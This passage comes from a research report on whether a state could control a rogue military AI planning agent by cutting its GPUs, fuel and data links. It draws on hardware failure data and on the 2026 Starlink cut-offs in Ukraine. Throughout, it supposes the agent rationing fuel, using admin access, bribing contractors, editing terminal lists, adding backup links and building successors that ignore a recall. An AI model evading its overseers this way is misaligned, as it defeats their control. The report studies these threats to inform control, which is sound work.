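Much of the public data comes from training runs, in which thousands of GPUs work on one model and a single fault can stop them all. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* takes the 148 that came from faulty GPUs and the 72 that came from their memory and converts them into a yearly rate:

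- (148 + 72) / 16,384 = 1.3 percent in 54 days
- 1.3 percent × 365 / 54 = about 9 percent a year

At that rate, about three-quarters of the chips would still be working after three years. Even this figure probably overstates the loss, because jobs can be interrupted without a chip failing permanently. *Leto* (2026) separates faults that a restart on the same hardware can fix from those that need a reset, a repair or a new part. Across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, restarts on the same machines fixed 23 percent of failures. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, restarts could fix 73 percent.

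The distinction between an interruption and a permanent hardware loss matters a great deal for newer, larger clusters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs. If every interruption had destroyed a different server, more than half of the servers would have been gone within a year. But the job lost only 3 to 5 percent of its time, and software found and removed most of the faulty machines. Some faults still needed engineers, who traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven machines. Some of those investigations took days.

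Two other clusters give a better idea of permanent losses. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a cluster of 128 second-hand Nvidia V100s that ran for a year. It had 58 incidents, but only 8 required a new part, and only one of those parts was a GPU. The Titan supercomputer ran from 2012 to 2019 and had 19,319 GPUs. *SSH-Net* (2026) counts 4,220 of them (22 percent) that had at least one serious failure in that time.

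*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites higher hardware failure rates in IBM's AI clusters, at 2 to 5 percent a month, and many of these failures required repairs by the vendor. Without any repairs, 22 to 46 percent of the hardware would be lost in a year.

| Cluster | What the figure counts | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, from *ReviveMoE* | Hardware failures, many needing vendor repair | 22–46% |
| Llama 3, from Tom's Hardware | GPU and memory faults that stopped training | 9% |
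| Second-hand V100s, from *DumpsterCluster* | Parts replaced, mostly CPUs, per GPU in the cluster | 6% |
| Titan, from *SSH-Net* | First serious failure of a GPU, averaged over seven years | 3–4% |

Tom's Hardware also repeats a claim that data-centre GPUs last only one to three years. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces it to an anonymous investor quoting an anonymous Google engineer, and notes that over 95 percent of Titan's best-cooled GPUs survived three years. Newer chips run hotter, so Titan's figures may overstate how long they last. *Leto* cites one study in which uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on Nvidia's H100 as on the older A100. Still, the hard data mostly supports Goedecke's view that GPUs last longer than three years.

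How long an agent can withstand a 9 percent yearly loss of GPUs depends on how many spares it has. If a planner has exactly 32 GPUs and needs all of them, there is an even chance that one will fail within 12 weeks. If it has 1,000, it will take more than 35 years to get down to 32, or between five and six years at the worst IBM rate. Long before then, the failure of other equipment, such as a cooling pump or a network switch, would probably have stopped the site, so withholding spare parts for the building may be more effective than withholding processors.

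### Doing the same work on less hardware

Chips wear out slowly, and each year a model of a given ability needs fewer of them. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Some of that fall came from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. To remove those effects, they looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left an improvement of about 3 times a year from better models and software.

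If the number of GPUs needed fell at that rate, a job that needs 32 today would need about 11 next year, 4 the year after and 1 the year after that. This is only a rough guide, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of computing, while the minimum number of GPUs depends mainly on memory. The estimated rate is also uncertain, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90 percent range of 1.5 to 6.8 times a year for the science test.

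But memory needs have also been falling. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that by April 2026 a model that fits on one H100 matched a mid-level setting of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. The smaller model has 27 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Epoch AI, a research group, found in 2025 that a gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best available 6 to 12 months earlier, although it warns that developers often tune small models to do well on tests. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the best open model that could run on a top MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 on Artificial Analysis's index in two years, while the laptop's memory stayed at 128 gigabytes.

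Electricity use is falling too, which matters more for drones. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) finds that the accuracy local models deliver per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025 through improvements in both models and chips. These gains are not yet enough to put a planner on a small drone. Steckler notes that reasoning models running on drones still decide far too slowly for combat.

The number of parameters a model needs to store facts has not shrunk. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested open-weight models on 1,400 factual questions, many of them very obscure, and found that newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. A model can work out the answer to a sum, but it has to store a fact such as the year a particular contest began, and it can store only about 2 to 4 bits of fact per parameter. The small models that matched GPT-5 overall did much worse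 on factual recall. A small planning model might therefore reason well about a harbour but lack the facts about it. However, an agent could look these up in maps and equipment manuals kept on an ordinary disk, so this would be a serious handicap only if it had not saved them before the cut-off.

All of these gains are in running a model. Separate gains in training reduce the computing needed to create one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved every nine months. Training gains would help an agent build a smaller successor but would not help it keep itself running.

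The difference matters because a better model published elsewhere does not make an isolated agent more efficient. The agent would have to download it, which might be easy. The laptop article lists a 27-billion-parameter model that compresses to 15 gigabytes, which would take 20 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. But the agent would then be handing its job to another developer's model, which might obey the recall. To get a smaller model that shared its aims, the agent would have to train one or compress itself by storing its parameters less precisely. Compression takes little computing. The same article describes a 284-billion-parameter model that a volunteer compressed to 81 gigabytes, with some loss of quality.

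So falling hardware needs mostly weaken the state's control over future agents, which will need fewer chips from the start. But Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the *best* models is rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because they are bigger and reason for longer. An agent can therefore run on less and less hardware if last year's ability is enough for its job, but not if it has to outperform an enemy's newest planner.

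### When the data centre is far away

If its data link fails, a planner in a distant data centre can be useless even when it has all the power and chips it needs. Kaluderovic imagines a Ukrainian attack with 800 drones that rely on Western cloud servers. After 18 minutes, Russian jamming cuts the link. The drones keep following their last instructions, so when the Russian guns move, nobody can redirect the drones sent to hit them.

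The scenario is invented, but its bandwidth figures are real. One high-definition video feed from a drone takes about 10 megabits per second. A Starlink terminal can send between 10 and 30, so one to three feeds can fill it. No commander would ask for video from all 800 drones, which would take 8,000 megabits per second, or at least 267 terminals.

Orders and positions need far less bandwidth than video. If each of the 800 drones sent a one-kilobyte status report every second, the total would be 6.4 megabits per second, which a single terminal can carry. As a link fails, the planner therefore loses video well before it loses the ability to give orders. Drones that can recognise objects themselves could send a line of text instead of video, so a poor connection would carry many more reports. To stop a planner from giving orders, a state has to cut the link almost completely, and most jamming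 doesn't do that for long.

The war has pushed Ukraine to depend on remote servers. By mid-2022 its ministries, universities and companies had moved more than ten petabytes of data to foreign clouds, where Russian missiles could not reach it. Kaluderovic counts about 58 data centres in Ukraine and 251 in Russia, and Russian strikes have destroyed roughly half of Ukraine's pre-war generating capacity. She thinks Ukraine's current way of fighting would collapse within days if the country lost its satellite links. Russian units lost theirs in February 2026, when SpaceX cut off unregistered Starlink terminals.

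Her remedy is to spread computing across four layers: foreign clouds for training and long-term analysis, protected data centres inside the country, rugged servers with brigades and battalions, and processors on the drones. A battalion's server might cost $2 million, or $5 million with armour, power and cooling. It could manage hundreds of drones without an outside connection.

Such servers would also weaken the state's control over its own agent. Eight H200s, the minimum for the smaller models in the energy study, fit in one server that needs about 13 kilowatts with cooling. A trailer generator can supply that from about 90 litres of diesel a day. Once the planner runs in a container behind the front, the state can no longer isolate it by closing an account with a cloud company. It has to control the generator's diesel supply instead, which is difficult because an army keeps diesel in so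 many places.

### Which inputs bite in time

The estimates range from immediate failure to years of operation. A remote planner loses contact with its forces as soon as the link drops, a server without a generator stops within minutes, and a battery drone stops within the hour. Generator fuel lasts from half a day to a few days. Ship fuel and ammunition last for weeks, as do engines without upkeep, and processors last for years.

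It is harder to estimate how soon a cutoff of drone parts would take effect. China supplies many of the flight controllers, motors and sensors in Ukrainian drones, and RUSI (2025), a British defence think tank, reports that China is also restricting or closely scrutinising Ukraine's access to the permanent magnets used in motors. Stopping those exports would not affect drones already in storage. A force that uses up drones as fast as Ukraine does would feel the effect within weeks or months, once its finished stock ran out, while a fleet of ships that each last twenty years would hardly be affected for a long time.

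Withholding an input that wears out slowly gives little leverage in a short war. Suppose the Pentagon had stopped supplying new processors to a planning agent on the first day of the war with Iran. At a loss rate of 9 percent a year, the agent would have lost about 1 percent of its chips by day 38, when American forces had struck 13,000 targets. Even at IBM's worst rate, it would have lost about 6 percent. An agent with any spare capacity could ignore the threat, since *m* would be close to 1. The same threat might work on an agent whose plans ran for a decade.

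If an input runs out very quickly, the agent may have no time to comply. If a drone over the sea needs half an hour to fly home and has 20 minutes of battery left, it will be lost whether or not the agent gives in. A useful input runs out before the agent can finish its job, but lasts long enough for the agent to receive the threat, work out that it is genuine and bring its forces back. In the strait, boats with four days of fuel that are one day from port leave the navy and the agent three days to settle the matter. With a month's fuel, the agent might finish its job before the boats had to turn back.

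### Wartime use, rationing and scavenging

These calculations rest mostly on makers' specifications and peacetime records. Some supplies run out faster in war, when cold weather drains batteries, ships burn more fuel evading attacks, and generators run for weeks instead of for a monthly test. Steckler notes that earlier Switchblades struggled in Ukraine despite costing about $100,000 each.

The bigger error is probably that the formula underestimates how long an agent lasts, because it assumes the agent keeps using supplies at the same rate after deliveries stop. Armies use less when supplies run short. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) estimates that in 2022 Russia fired 40,000 to 60,000 artillery shells a day, while limited stocks held Ukraine to between 5,000 and 7,000. A store of 600,000 shells would last 10 to 15 days at the Russian rate and 86 to 120 days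 at the Ukrainian one. Ukraine had less firepower as a result, but it kept fighting.

Drone units also ration their drones. OSW (2025), a Polish think tank, estimates that a Ukrainian brigade needs about 2,500 first-person-view drones a month but uses several hundred. If it uses 500 a month, a stock meant for one month would last five months.

An agent denied ammunition could compensate by improving its drones' guidance software. Steckler cites a finding by CSIS, a Washington think tank, that AI guidance raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of these ranges, 1,000 guided drones would reach as many targets as 5,000 unguided ones. They might not do five times the damage of 1,000 unguided drones, however, because the strikes are still imprecise.

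Ships and data centres can cut their fuel use even further. The power needed to push a large hull through the water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so halving Sea Hunter's speed would cut its fuel use per hour to about an eighth. In principle its endurance would rise from 35 days to 280, although its electronics would use some of the extra fuel and its engines would still need servicing. If a 10-megawatt data centre with 12 hours of fuel shut down everything except one 53-kilowatt planner, the fuel could in principle last about 94 days. Big generators waste a lot of fuel at low load, so the true figure would be lower, but still much longer than 12 hours. An agent with administrator access to the building's systems could shut down the other loads in seconds.

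Scavenging is harder to estimate because it depends on what is available nearby and who will fetch it. The second-hand V100s in *DumpsterCluster* cost about $60 each and could serve a model with 70 billion parameters. Its builders provided 10 percent more capacity than they needed to allow for failures. A state cannot withhold chips that companies are throwing away from an agent with money and a willing contractor. Fuel is almost as easy to find in a busy port. An agent at sea has fewer chances to scavenge, but it can ration its fuel. Four days of fuel could last for weeks if the agent let its boats drift with their engines off between patrols, so a navy that issued that much could not count on the boats returning on the fifth day.

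## Field evidence: cutting data links in Ukraine

According to the engineering estimates, few shortages stop a remotely directed force as fast as the loss of its data link. In February 2026, SpaceX disconnected the Starlink terminals that Russian forces were using in Ukraine without the company's permission, and soldiers on both sides were describing the results within days. This was a natural experiment, because it changed one thing and left most others alone. The Russian army lost its best internet connection along the whole front but kept its fuel, ammunition and men.

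### What the terminals did

Starlink's satellites fly low, so their signals arrive with little delay, and a terminal about the size of a laptop can carry live video. SpaceX does not offer the service in Russia. The Insider's *No connection* describes how Russian buyers imported terminals through third countries and opened accounts in other people's names. Some units mounted terminals on horses. Officers used the terminals to watch video from reconnaissance drones, correct artillery fire and guide small groups of infantry between positions.

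In late 2025 Russian units also began putting Starlink terminals on attack drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) describes the Molniya, a mass-produced drone made partly of plywood and foam, with an average range of 30 km. Starlink let a distant operator watch through its camera and steer it much further, and Ukrainian jammers had little effect. In January these drones hit trucks up to 100 km behind the front, on the highway that supplies Ukrainian troops near Pokrovsk. *Starlink Shutdown Blunts Russia’s Newest Battlefield Advantage* (Malenko, 2026) gives Ukrainian cost estimates of $500 to $800 for the drone and $300 to $500 for the terminal.

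A faster drone, the BM-35, could reportedly fly up to 500 km with Starlink. In late January, one flew past the windows of Ukraine's cabinet offices in Kyiv, according to DroneXL's summary of an investigation by The Atlantic. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, took evidence of such flights to SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, and asked him to cut off the drones' Starlink access.

### The speed limit and the approved list

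In the first of two steps, SpaceX was disconnecting any terminal that moved faster than a set speed by 31 January. The Insider gives the limit as 90 km/h, and Tech Newsday's *Ukraine says Starlink curbs have slowed Russian drone attacks* gives it as 75 km/h. A terminal in a trench kept working, but a BM-35 drone cruising at 150 to 200 km/h lost its link. The limit did not cover some Russian reconnaissance drones, which fly at only 40 to 60 km/h.

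Ukrainian soldiers registered their terminals on an approved list through DELTA, the army's battle-management software, and civilians used a government website or service centre. On 5 February SpaceX disconnected every terminal in Ukraine and the occupied territories that was not on the list. DroneXL reports that SpaceX engineers had built the software for this in a day.

Registration was harder because only half of Ukraine's roughly 200,000 terminals had come through official channels, so purchase records could not be used to tell Ukrainian users from Russian ones. Even so, OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system* cites Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence ministry adviser, who said that the vast majority of Ukrainian users had registered and that Ukrainian forces had no serious problems. Ukraine could therefore ask for the cut-off with little disruption to its own forces, while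 Russia stood to lose more. Hirschman thought this kind of imbalance gave one trading partner power over another.

### What failed at once

Russian command posts lost their live video. Alexander Sladkov, a Russian pro-war commentator, wrote that control over parts of the front had gone back to where it was in 2022. Troops returned to radios and field telephones. *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline* (Naber, 2026) quotes an intercepted transmission in which a Russian soldier said only "radios, cables and pigeons" were left. A Ukrainian deputy battalion commander near Lyman told Post that Russian drone pilots now had to report by radio, where the Ukrainians could listen in.

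The shutdown most affected the Russian drones that had carried Starlink terminals. A Ukrainian officer quoted in Free Russia Forum's *After Starlink Shutdown for Russia, Number of Its Recon Drones* (2026) said that Molniya strikes towards Pavlohrad, at the far end of the supply highway, had practically stopped. Some of those drones had each carried and released several smaller ones. Rubikon, Russia's elite drone unit, stopped posting videos of strikes deep in the Ukrainian rear. UNITED24 Media (2026), a Ukrainian government outlet, reports Beskrestnov's view that the shutdown also disrupted Russian plans for a larger campaign with uncrewed boats.

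Ukraine also used the cut-off to target Russian forces. When Russian soldiers looked online for someone to reconnect their terminals, Ukrainian activists offered a fake service that collected the details of 2,420 of them. According to Adams, in *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces*, Ukrainian artillery and drones then attacked many of the terminals near the front. Some of the damage Russian units suffered that month therefore came from attacks on their terminals rather than from losing the connection.

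### How much fighting power Russia lost

The most quoted figure comes from a Ukrainian drone operator near Pokrovsk, call sign Giovanni. He told Adams he thought the Russians had lost 50 percent of their offensive capacity. He mentioned supporting numbers, but Adams does not give them.

A Ukrainian military spokesman for the southern front gave Malenko a much lower figure, saying that drone attacks there had fallen by as much as 15 percent and that this had coincided with a change in the weather and a regrouping of Russian forces. Brigadier General Andrii Biletski, who commands Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, told The Independent that Russian strikes had become about 20 to 40 percent less effective in two weeks. Welsch lists that range among his main findings in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIV*, but he took it from the same interview, so it is still one general's estimate.

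These figures measure different things and may conflict less than they seem to. If attacks fell by 15 percent and each did 30 percent less damage, total damage would fall by about 40 percent (0.85 × 0.70 = 0.595), which is fairly close to Giovanni's figure. But this calculation assumes that Biletski meant damage per attack, which he did not say, and that one sector was typical of the others.

The estimates of regained territory vary even more. The Insider gives more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, based on the Institute for the Study of War's data, and a more cautious figure of 49. Naber's 77 square miles is almost exactly 200 square kilometres, so it may not be an independent estimate. Kitachayev (2026), in *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia’s War Effort?*, reports Ukrainian media claims of up to 300. Ukraine's top general, Oleksandr Syrsky, claimed more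 than 400 over a month. The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and partly because sources disagree about what counts as regained. DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping project, marked much of the ground as a grey zone that neither side held, and a spokesman for Ukraine's Southern Command disputed reports of a major counter-offensive.

| Claim | Who made it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
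| 50% loss of offensive capacity | One Ukrainian drone operator | A personal judgement with no published count |
| Up to 15% fewer drone attacks | Spokesman for the southern front | One sector, where weather and deployments also changed |
| 20–40% less effective strikes | Commander of a Ukrainian corps | Covers about 12% of the front and leaves "effective" undefined |
| 49 to more than 400 km² regained | Analysts, Ukrainian media and Ukraine's top general | Different periods, and disputed control of the ground |

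Ukraine's General Staff publishes a daily count of combat engagements, but it is weak evidence that the restrictions reduced the fighting. The count fell by at least 40 percent, from 338 on 1 February to no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February. But the average for January and February was about 180 a day, so 1 February was unusually violent and the following week was close to normal. The fall also began three days before the approved list took effect, so only the speed limit could have contributed to it.

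Other parts of the front barely changed. CEPA, a Washington think tank, quotes a Ukrainian soldier near Vovchansk who saw no major difference, although a mortar commander near Huliaipole found it much calmer. OSW recorded Russian advances near Sloviansk and in Kostiantynivka in the same week that Ukraine attacked in the south. Russia's long-range drone campaign grew from 143 launches a night in January to 181 in February, by Welsch's count. Most long-range drones had never depended on Starlink, so this growth is compatible with a heavy loss among the drones that did.

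### Other explanations

Russia damaged its own communications in the same month. On 10 February its internet regulator began slowing Telegram, a messaging app that Russian units used to share coordinates, drone video and air-defence warnings. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?*, calls this and the loss of Starlink a double blow, though she adds that the authorities agreed to delay the slowdown in the war zone. The slowdown cannot explain why the Molniya strikes disappeared, because Ukrainian officers were already reporting their disappearance by 10 February, but it could explain some later events. The Institute for the Study of War found that Russia lost ground overall in April, for the first time since summer 2024. Sedlák (2026), in *Ukrainian battlefield gains expose Russia’s communications problems*, blames this on disruption to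 both Starlink and Telegram. By then, the effects of the two could not be clearly separated.

Other factors also affected the ground war. Sedlák notes that reports of new Ukrainian offensives began to appear shortly before the cut-off. Ukraine had also moved large forces to the south, which could have won ground even if the enemy's internet had been working perfectly. Some of the Ukrainian soldiers who told Adams that little had changed suggested that the weather and planned troop rotations also had an effect.

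Nearly all the witnesses had a reason to distort their accounts. Ukrainian commanders depend on Starlink and had just asked its owner for a favour, so they had reason to praise the result. Russian officials said the cut-off had no effect, and one claimed that a few units had used Starlink mainly to mislead the enemy. Russian pro-war bloggers described chaos. Their accounts are more convincing because they embarrassed their own side, but many bloggers were also campaigning against the defence ministry or raising money for replacement equipment.

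The accounts agree best that cutting the data links reduced Russian use of Starlink. Ukrainian officers saw the Starlink-guided drones disappear, Rubikon's videos of deep strikes stopped, and internet traffic data from the company Cloudflare showed a drop in Starlink use. With fewer long-range drones and worse communications, the Russian army probably fought less well in some sectors. How much less well is a guess, and the territorial gains are weak evidence of it because so much else affects who holds a village.

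### How Russia adapted

OSW reports that by 9 February, four days after the list took effect, mass deliveries of substitute terminals for Russia's Yamal and Express satellites were reaching the front. These satellites orbit much higher than Starlink's, so signals take longer and the dishes on the ground are larger. One pro-war channel quoted by The Insider complained that wind or snow could knock a dish out of position, that 50 gigabytes cost 6,000 roubles, and that the real speed was only enough to send a message.

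| When | Substitute | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| First days | Radios and field telephones | Easy to overhear, or slow to lay |
| From 9 February | Yamal and Express terminals | Slow, bulky and easy to spot |
| By March | Wi-Fi relays to forward positions | Crews and antennas exposed to drones |
| By May | New Russian satellite terminals in large quantities | Still less efficient than Starlink |
| By August | Mesh modems on most long-range attack drones | Many drones needed at once |
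| By November | Russia's own low-orbit satellites | A young and probably small network |

Relay drones extended the range of ordinary radio. The relay drone circles between the operator and the attack drone and passes signals in both directions. Malenko points out that this takes extra crews and aircraft to do what one Starlink terminal had done.

In a mesh network, every drone carries a modem that forwards messages for the others, so an operator can reach a distant drone through whichever neighbours are still in contact. Suppose a message must pass through three relays, and each has a 30 percent chance of failing. A single chain works only 34 percent of the time (0.7³). With two drones available at each stage, a stage fails only if both drones do, so the chance of success rises to 75 percent (0.91³). Jamming one drone then has little effect, because the defender must break every route to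 the attack drone to isolate it.

According to Beskrestnov, mesh modems let operators control drones up to 600 km away. Russia had been fitting them to its Shahed attack drones since the previous autumn, and used a group of these drones to hit a bus on 1 February. But the method depends on flying many modem-equipped drones together. The Institute for the Study of War doubted that Russia could use it to match January's precise strikes on moving vehicles.

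Russian commanders also turned to weapons that needed no link to an operator. A Ukrainian spokesman said in mid-February that attacks by small drones near Zaporizhzhia had fallen while glide-bomb strikes had increased. Other Russians tried to get Starlink back by paying Ukrainians to register terminals. One Russian channel claimed to know of 200 cases in which this worked, though SpaceX can see when a terminal registered in Ukraine turns up behind Russian lines. Russian troops were still using Starlink in isolated cases in July, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росіяни хитрі. У ДШВ розповіли, чи використовує ворог Starlink на фронті* (2026).

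Forecasts of Russia's recovery varied widely. Biletski expected a partial one within a month or two, the former Ukrainian intelligence officer Ivan Stupak thought Ukraine had about three months, and the Institute for the Study of War estimated that Russia would need at least half a year to recreate some of what it had lost. Biletski doubted that Russia would fully match Starlink even in three to five years.

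Nobody seems to have published a figure for how much capacity Russia recovered. Voice and text returned within days and poorer internet service within weeks, but live video for forward units took months and may still be patchy. By August Russia was launching about 5,000 Geran attack drones (its version of the Shahed) a month and had moved most of its long-range attack drones to mesh networks. It had recovered much of its ability to steer them, but probably less of the ability a $400 terminal had given it to hit distant targets cheaply and precisely.

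In February Russia had only six test satellites in orbit for Rassvet, its equivalent of Starlink. Flynn (2026) reports in *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia was using the network for military communications over Ukraine by November. If Rassvet grows, the next foreign provider to cut off Russia's access will achieve much less.

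### Drones that need no radio link

Russia was replacing radio with optical fibre on its smaller drones before it lost Starlink. A fibre-optic drone carries a reel of thin glass fibre that unwinds as it flies. The fibre takes video back to the pilot and commands out to the drone as pulses of light, so there is no radio signal to jam. The pilot can also leave the drone lying beside a road with its link intact and wake it when a truck approaches. Fibre shortens the drone's range, because the drone has to carry all the fibre it will use.

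In spring 2025, Rubikon used fibre-optic drones to damage or destroy hundreds of Ukrainian vehicles in Russia's Kursk region within a few weeks. *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russia was launching 10,000 first-person-view drones a day by August 2026, and that 60 percent of them used fibre in some key sectors. Both figures appear alongside the work of Tatarigami, a Ukrainian analyst. Reliable hit rates for fibre-optic drones are harder to find, and counts of destroyed trucks leave out the drones that missed.

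On-board target guidance, such as The Fourth Law's module, removes the need for a data link only at the end of the flight. Once the pilot marks a target on the video, software on the drone tracks that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the drone loses signal as it descends behind trees or into a jammer's range.

At the midpoints of the CSIS ranges that Steckler cites, 15 percent of unguided drones and 75 percent of guided drones reach their targets. If an enemy cut the links of 60 out of 100 guided drones before their pilots had marked a target, the other 40 would still reach 30 targets, twice as many as 100 unguided drones would. Better guidance can therefore outweigh a severe loss of communications if some pilots stay connected long enough to choose a target.

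No good public count exists of how many drones carry this software. The Institute for the Study of War lists AI components among the parts found in Russian Gerans, along with cameras and modems, but the label could cover anything from image tracking to route planning. RFE/RL's *Russia's Starlink Setback* reports that after the cut-off Russia kept using drones with radio control or autonomous guidance, with some loss of accuracy and speed.

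### Fibre and modems from China

Fibre-optic drones cannot be jammed, but they may still depend on foreign suppliers. Russian industry cannot make enough optical fibre for its drones, according to Axe, so Russia buys it from China. Chinese shipments to Russia rose from 119,000 miles in May 2025 to 328,000 miles (about 528,000 km) in August. Ukraine received 72 miles from China that month.

At 10 km of fibre per drone, the August shipment would equip about 53,000 drones, or 1,700 a day. If 60 percent of Russia's 10,000 daily drones used fibre, they would need 1.8 million km a month, more than three times the August shipment. Many reels are longer than 10 km, which would widen the gap. So either supply has grown a great deal since then, or the 60 percent share applies to only a small part of the front.

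Russia's mesh networks also depend on foreign equipment. Russia came to rely on the XK-F358, a modem that the Chinese company Shenzhen Xingkai Technology sells from its catalogue. Each Geran drone flies only once, so 5,000 launches a month could use up as many as 5,000 modems. Russian forces also use foreign Wi-Fi relays. CEPA cites researchers who found that the American company Ubiquiti had made about 80 percent of the radio-bridge equipment at Russian combat positions.

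Russia therefore now depends on Chinese manufacturers instead of SpaceX, and they have shown little sign of wanting to stop selling. Tatarigami wants Ukraine's allies to extend sanctions from individual companies to the whole supply chain, including the makers of reels and fibre-making equipment. That would be slow, because off-the-shelf products can pass through many resellers.

Russia's new dependence on Chinese fibre and modems would also take longer to exploit. SpaceX sells a service, so it could stop every unapproved terminal on the same day. Fibre and modems already in Russian depots would keep working whatever Beijing decided, and Russia could look for other suppliers before its stocks ran out. A state that wants to control an agent can therefore act much faster through a service it can withdraw than through components it has already delivered.

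### Washington and Ukraine's satellite link

Eight months after the Russian cut-off, Ukraine faced one too, this time tied to a US demand that it stop attacking Russian oil refineries. President Trump blamed those attacks for high energy prices. On 9 October, American envoys expressed their frustration to Ukrainian officials at a meeting in Miami. During the night of 13–14 October, Ukrainian drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began to lose their connections when flying at high speed.

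Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) puts the speed threshold at 160 km/h on 14 October and 60 to 80 km/h the next day, before it rose again. h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026) cites Ukrainian reports of trouble at 110 to 120 km/h and says the threshold was back at 160 km/h by 15 October. The limits disrupted strike missions and slowed the interceptor drones Ukraine uses against Shaheds.

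The cuts did not make Ukraine obey. On 15 October, President Zelensky said that Ukraine would resume the refinery strikes (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Ukraine to resume refinery strikes after U.S. cuts intelligence sharing, Starlink*, 2026). *Ukraine resumes strikes on Russian refineries after pause due to sustained pressure* (YAC News, 2026) dates the end of a two-week pause to 30 October, when Ukraine hit a refinery at Novokuibyshevsk. It is unclear whether Ukraine paused twice or took two weeks to act on Zelensky's announcement. The Starshield speed limits were back by 12 November (Taradiuk, *Starshield speed restrictions return, hampering efforts to intercept Russian drones, Zelensky says*, 2026).

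American pressure therefore produced a short pause at best. The satellite link was only part of that pressure, since officials had also threatened to withhold warnings of Russian missile launches. The order of events may have weakened the threat. *Ukraine is going back to hitting Russian oil after its Trump-pressured pause* (Zoria, 2026) describes Ukraine losing both missile warnings and drone links in connection with a pause it had already made. This lowers *B*, the value of obeying in the restraint condition, because a government that loses its satellite link even while it complies has little reason to keep complying.

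Washington also never clearly stated its terms for ending the penalty, and it could hardly do so while denying that it had imposed one. Officials told Banco and Slattery that the order came from inside the White House, but the White House called the disruption a technical malfunction.

The speed limit hurt an American partner in the middle of a war. Ukraine had just retaken 277 square kilometres north of Lyman, and the drones holding the new line lost their links above about 160 km/h, according to *Starlink helped Ukraine pull off Operation Vivaldi* (Axe, 2026). A total cut-off would have done far more damage, which may be why Washington chose a speed limit, but the milder penalty also left Ukraine able to carry on.

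### What carries over to an AI agent

The February cut-off was a case of denial. SpaceX never offered to reconnect Russian terminals if Russia stopped attacking the highway, so the episode cannot show whether a threat would have changed anyone's choices. It also involved a foreign company acting against human soldiers rather than a state restraining its own machines. The October limits come closer to leverage, but Ukraine's government was fighting for national survival and had to answer to its public. An AI agent might yield more easily than that government did, or not at all, depending on what it values.

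The physical effects apply better to military AI. Human soldiers limited the damage in February because an infantry commander without internet can still see, use judgement and follow standing orders. A planning model in a distant data centre has no such fallback once it loses contact with its vehicles. The Starlink-guided drones, whose deep strikes almost stopped, are therefore a better guide to what a remote planner would lose than the estimates of 15 to 50 percent for whole sectors. A force with capable models on each vehicle would behave more like the infantry.

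An agent might also manage with a much poorer link than Russian commanders wanted. The commanders missed live video most, but orders and position reports need so little bandwidth that even a slow satellite terminal might carry them.

In one respect, identifying the right terminals would be harder for a navy than it was in Ukraine. Ukraine's list of approved terminals kept outsiders off the network, and location data helped SpaceX catch those who got around it. A navy's own agent would start on the approved list, and its boats may be sailing among ships the navy still controls. The navy could remove the forty boats from the list by serial number, but this would fail if the agent could edit the list or use another ship's connection. Location data is not fully reliable either, since DroneXL reports that Ukrainian units worried about earlier restrictions hacked Starlink's positioning system to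 avoid forced shutdowns.

An AI agent with money could bribe someone to register a terminal for it, as Russian agents did. But a state could also set a trap for the AI agent with a fake registration service, like the one that exposed the positions of more than 2,400 Russian terminals in a week when their users tried to get back onto the network.

Most of Russia's substitutes needed many people. Soldiers climbed masts under fire, extra crews flew relay drones, and Chinese workers made the fibre. An AI agent without willing people or suitable robots could not copy these substitutes quickly. It could still change software on its own, such as by switching its drones to guidance that was already installed.

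Surprise made the February cut-off more damaging, because Russian units had no good replacement ready. Using a cut-off as leverage requires warning the agent, which gives it time to prepare. The navy would lose little by warning boats that were already at sea, since they could not fit new antennas there. An agent with a month's notice, a budget and a helpful contractor could have a second link installed before the navy cut the first.

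## Field evidence: withholding ammunition, parts and software

A force can stockpile ammunition, spare parts and software, which it can't do with a satellite link, so it has more time to decide how to respond when someone withholds them. Responses varied widely in four cases. Russia's Wagner mercenaries mutinied, while Iran kept some of its American fighter jets flying for more than four decades. The American drone maker Skydio rationed its batteries. The Pentagon replaced an AI company that refused to lift two limits on military use.

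### Wagner's ammunition

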